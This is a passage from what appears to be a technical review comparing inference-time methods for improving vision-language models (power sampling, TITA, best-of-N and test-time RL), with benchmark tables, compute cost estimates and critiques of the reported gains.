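|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 54.0 | 61.3 | 70.0 | 47.1 | 27.3 |
| Power sampling | 53.4 | 52.7 | 63.1 | 72.0 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| With the visual check | 53.8 | 53.6 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 49.5 | 30.9 |
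| With all terms | 54.6 | 54.9 | 64.0 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 30.9 |
| With all terms and plans | 54.3 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 30.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 56.1 | 55.5 | 65.0 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 32.9 |

Sampling with all terms has a higher average score than the other three RL-trained models, which average 53.0, 53.4 and 54.3. ThinkLite-VL-7B still scores higher than sampling on every benchmark. A fifth RL-trained model, VL-Rethinker-7B, has no MMStar score, but it beats sampling on the other four benchmarks by 1.4 to 4.2 points.

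Plain power sampling lowered the MMMU score by 1.3 points, so sharpening is not a safe default for visual questions. The extra terms also depend on each other. Adding the entropy term to power sampling without the visual check lowered the average score from 53.4 to 51.3, probably because it favoured confident mistakes.

The gains look smaller against the baselines in the paper's main table. Jiang and colleagues report that sampling raised Qwen3-VL-8B's MMStar score by 7.9 points, from 65.3 to 73.2, but the main table lists 70.9 for the same model, which would reduce the gain to 2.3. Sampling raised InternVL2.5-8B's score from 61.2 to 62.8, the same score the main table lists for that model without sampling.

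The same problem affects Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the four benchmarks with a listed score, sampling raises the average from 58.1 in the team's own run of the original model to 60.5, but the listed average is already 60.0. The listed scores may come from different prompts, so the team's own run is the fairer baseline for testing the method. But if a better prompt can recover most of the gain, a developer should try that before spending compute on sampling.

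Sampling used 22 to 24 times as many tokens as greedy decoding, or 15 to 18 times as many with plans. Jiang and colleagues don't compare this with simpler ways to use the same number of tokens. On MathVista, 5,665 tokens are enough to generate 23 ordinary answers and take a majority vote, which might work as well.

The experiments also don't measure the mismatch that RL supposedly suffers from. That would require testing an RL-trained model under its training conditions and again with a different decoding method or new kinds of input. The team compares final scores instead, and a higher score from sampling could have many causes. The team doesn't apply the sampler to any RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it isn't clear whether the gains from sampling and RL would add up.

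### Power sampling on harder text problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling and RL on the same text models. They used the settings from Karan and Du, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The two AIME sets have 30 problems each.

| Test and model | Greedy | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
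| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling helped on MATH-500 but stayed about 11 points behind RL. On AIME, it was no better than greedy decoding. It also raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. A loop becomes very predictable once it starts, so a method that favours likely text can favour loops. This supports the decision to add a repetition term for VLMs. The VLM answers were also much shorter, at 160 to 570 tokens on average, which may explain why power sampling worked better on VLMs.

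Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why power sampling can't fully replace RL. They generated answers with the original 4B model, but used the RL-trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the original's. This affected only 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL on 120 AIME problems.

Inserting the original model's top choice under the same rule, after the same opening word, recovered only about half of the gain. RL had therefore changed some of the model's preferences instead of just strengthening existing ones, while power sampling uses only the original preferences.

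### How many questions pay for a training run

With plans, sampling uses 3,710 tokens per MathVista question, 3,468 more than greedy decoding. A 7-billion-parameter model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the extra tokens take

$$2 \times 7\times10^{9} \times 3{,}468 \approx 4.9\times10^{13} \text{ operations.}$$

An NVIDIA A800 GPU can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second in BF16. Eight of them running at 40% of that rate perform about $8.6\times10^{19}$ operations in a day. The extra sampling for about 1.8 million questions therefore uses as much arithmetic as one day of training. Matching a run as long as the medical GRPO run, which took 883 GPU-hours, would take about 8 million questions.

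This estimate leaves out the compute for attention, the vision encoder, and creating and retrieving plans. It also assumes that the RL-trained model's answers are as long as the original model's and that all questions resemble those in MathVista. MathVision questions take 9,338 extra tokens each, which lowers the break-even point to about 660,000 questions.

However, developers pay for GPU time, and decoding uses GPUs much less efficiently than training does. If decoding reaches 5% of the peak rate, each question takes eight times as much GPU time as the estimate assumes, and the break-even point falls to about 220,000 questions. A service with 1,000 questions a day would reach it in seven months, and one with 100,000 a day in just over two days.

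Users also have to wait longer, because each rewrite starts from the result of the previous one. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 242-token greedy answer takes about five seconds. Sampling with plans takes about 37 seconds if the passes with and without the image run in parallel. Jiang and colleagues count tokens but don't report times.

Faster samplers would change these figures. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that choosing rewrite positions at random wastes compute on text the model already predicts with high confidence, so they concentrate rewrites where entropy is high. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewrites with an approximation that adjusts low-temperature sampling for likely continuations. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to the Metropolis-Hastings version at 7 to 40 times the speed. A sevenfold reduction in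 sampling compute would raise the break-even point from 220,000 questions to about 1.5 million. However, these tests used text models, and a VLM would still need the visual check.

### Guiding each token with a small model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, avoid rewriting altogether. Their method, TITA, trains a reward model of 1.5 billion parameters and runs it beside the frozen VLM. At each step, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities for every possible next token:

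$$\pi(y_t \mid I,q,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I,q,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t \mid I,q,y_{<t})^{\lambda}$$

Suppose the VLM gives 2018 a probability of 0.55 and 2019 a probability of 0.45, while the reward model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the best setting in the team's tests, 2019 rises to 0.58 and becomes the top choice.

The reward model learns from answers that a VLM writes itself. The VLM describes an image, then describes altered copies of it, such as crops or versions with higher contrast. It merges the descriptions of the altered copies into one answer, which the reward model is trained to prefer over the original description. GPT-4o's judgments matched that preference for 97% of questions from one dataset and 85% from another.

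Training the reward model took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for three methods that retrain LLaVA-1.5-7B. These figures don't include the time spent generating the pairs. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its hallucination column gives the share of captions that mention an object not in the image. In Critic-V, a second model gives feedback on the VLM's reasoning.

| Method | Time per answer | Captions with hallucinations | MMVet |
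|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 s | 37.1% | 61.8 |
| Critic-V | 7.9 s | 18.1% | 64.4 |
| TITA | 1.4 s | 10.5% | 65.0 |

TITA adds only 17% to the response time. By contrast, power sampling with the visual check barely changed the same hallucination measure, from 38.8% to 38.6%. However, a model can also lower this score by mentioning fewer objects, and Chen and colleagues don't report caption lengths. TITA's benefit may not extend to difficult reasoning. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mathematics part of the MMVet score was 7.7 both with and without TITA.

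### Choosing among several answers

Best-of-N is simpler, because the model writes several complete answers and a critic model picks one. InternVL3.5 tests this on models already trained with Cascade RL. The average over seven reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for the 4B model, 2.1 for the 8B model and 1.8 for the 241B model. Across all sizes tested, gains ranged from 1.1 points for the 38B model to 9.5 for the 1B model.

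The critic didn't help on every benchmark. On MathVerse, for example, the 4B model's score fell from 61.7 to 60.0. The team used best-of-N only for reasoning because it found no significant improvement on perception tests.

With eight answers, the model decodes eight times as much text, and the critic has to process all of it. But the answers don't depend on each other, so the software can generate them in parallel, and the wait is much less than eight times as long as for one answer. A Metropolis-Hastings sampler can't generate the successive rewrites of one answer in parallel.

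### Running RL on the test images

*TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) updates the model's weights at test time, using unlabeled images. The model samples 32 answers for each image, and each answer's reward is the fraction of the 32 that are the same as it. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

This works when the most common answer is right. In the sales chart example, suppose two of eight rollouts give the correct answer, 2019, and the other six answer 2018. The rewards are 0.25 and 0.75, so the advantages are −1.73 for each correct answer and +0.58 for each wrong one. With known answers, GRPO gave the same rollouts +1.73 and −0.58, so this method reverses the advantages and trains the model toward the wrong answer.

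A second reward penalises the entropy of the group of answers and is meant to control how much they vary. In Singh and colleagues' formula, this reward is the same for every answer in a group, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Their test scores were still better with it than without it. Either their software differs from the published formula, or the improvement comes from variation between runs.

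On eight image recognition datasets, InternVL3-8B's reported average rose from 66.7% to 95.7%, above GPT-4o's 93.4%. The text attributes the main results to adaptation on 20 images per dataset, but an appendix shows that these scores came from 500. With 20 images, InternVL3-8B averaged 78.7%, while InternVL3-2B reached 95.0%.

All the recognition questions had four options, and the starting scores suggest that some models struggled with the answer format. Before adaptation, InternVL3-8B scored 19.0% on RealWorldQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Its average over eight sets of visual questions rose from 38.1% to 55.6%, but the older and smaller InternVL2.5-4B scored 66.4% without any adaptation. Three models that had already been through RL gained between 0.1 and 2.0 points on seven sets of visual questions, which is probably a better guide to what a working model would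 gain.

In the team's timing test, answering normally took 25.5 seconds, adapting to 20 images took 3.8 minutes, and adapting to 500 took 1 hour and 38 minutes. Unlike sampling or using a critic, adaptation doesn't slow down later answers, as long as the questions are similar enough for the model to reuse the adapted weights.

### Which mismatches remain

None of these methods removes all four of the gaps between training and use. The table shows what happens to each one.

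| Method | Reward and real goal | Sampler and trainer | Decoding | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | Likelihood stands in for correctness | No new training, so no new gap | Ten rewrites only approximate the target | Stored plans may not suit new questions |
| TITA | The small model's preferences stand in for users' | No new gap in the VLM | Reward model learns from whole answers but guides single tokens | Reward model may not know the new images |
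| Best-of-N | The critic's mistakes affect the choice | No new gap | New gap, unless RL trained the policy for best-of-N | Critic may not know the new images |
| TTRV | The most common answer stands in for the right one | Same risk as other online RL | Trains on varied samples, then uses greedy decoding | Smaller gap, because it trains on images from use |

The first three methods leave the model frozen, so any weaknesses from earlier training remain. They also add a new component that the developer must test on unfamiliar inputs. TITA's reward model, for instance, learned mostly from images containing text, so the developer would need to test its effect on medical scans separately.

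More computation can also make results worse when the objective is poor. If the critic in best-of-N gives high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer, sampling more answers makes it more likely that one is of that kind. Power sampling has the same problem with likely mistakes, because its target favours them and more rewrites bring it closer to that target.

TTRV addresses input shift most directly, but every adaptation produces new weights. A developer who adapts the model to each customer's images would have to repeat the accuracy and safety tests each time, and those tests need labelled examples even though the adaptation doesn't.
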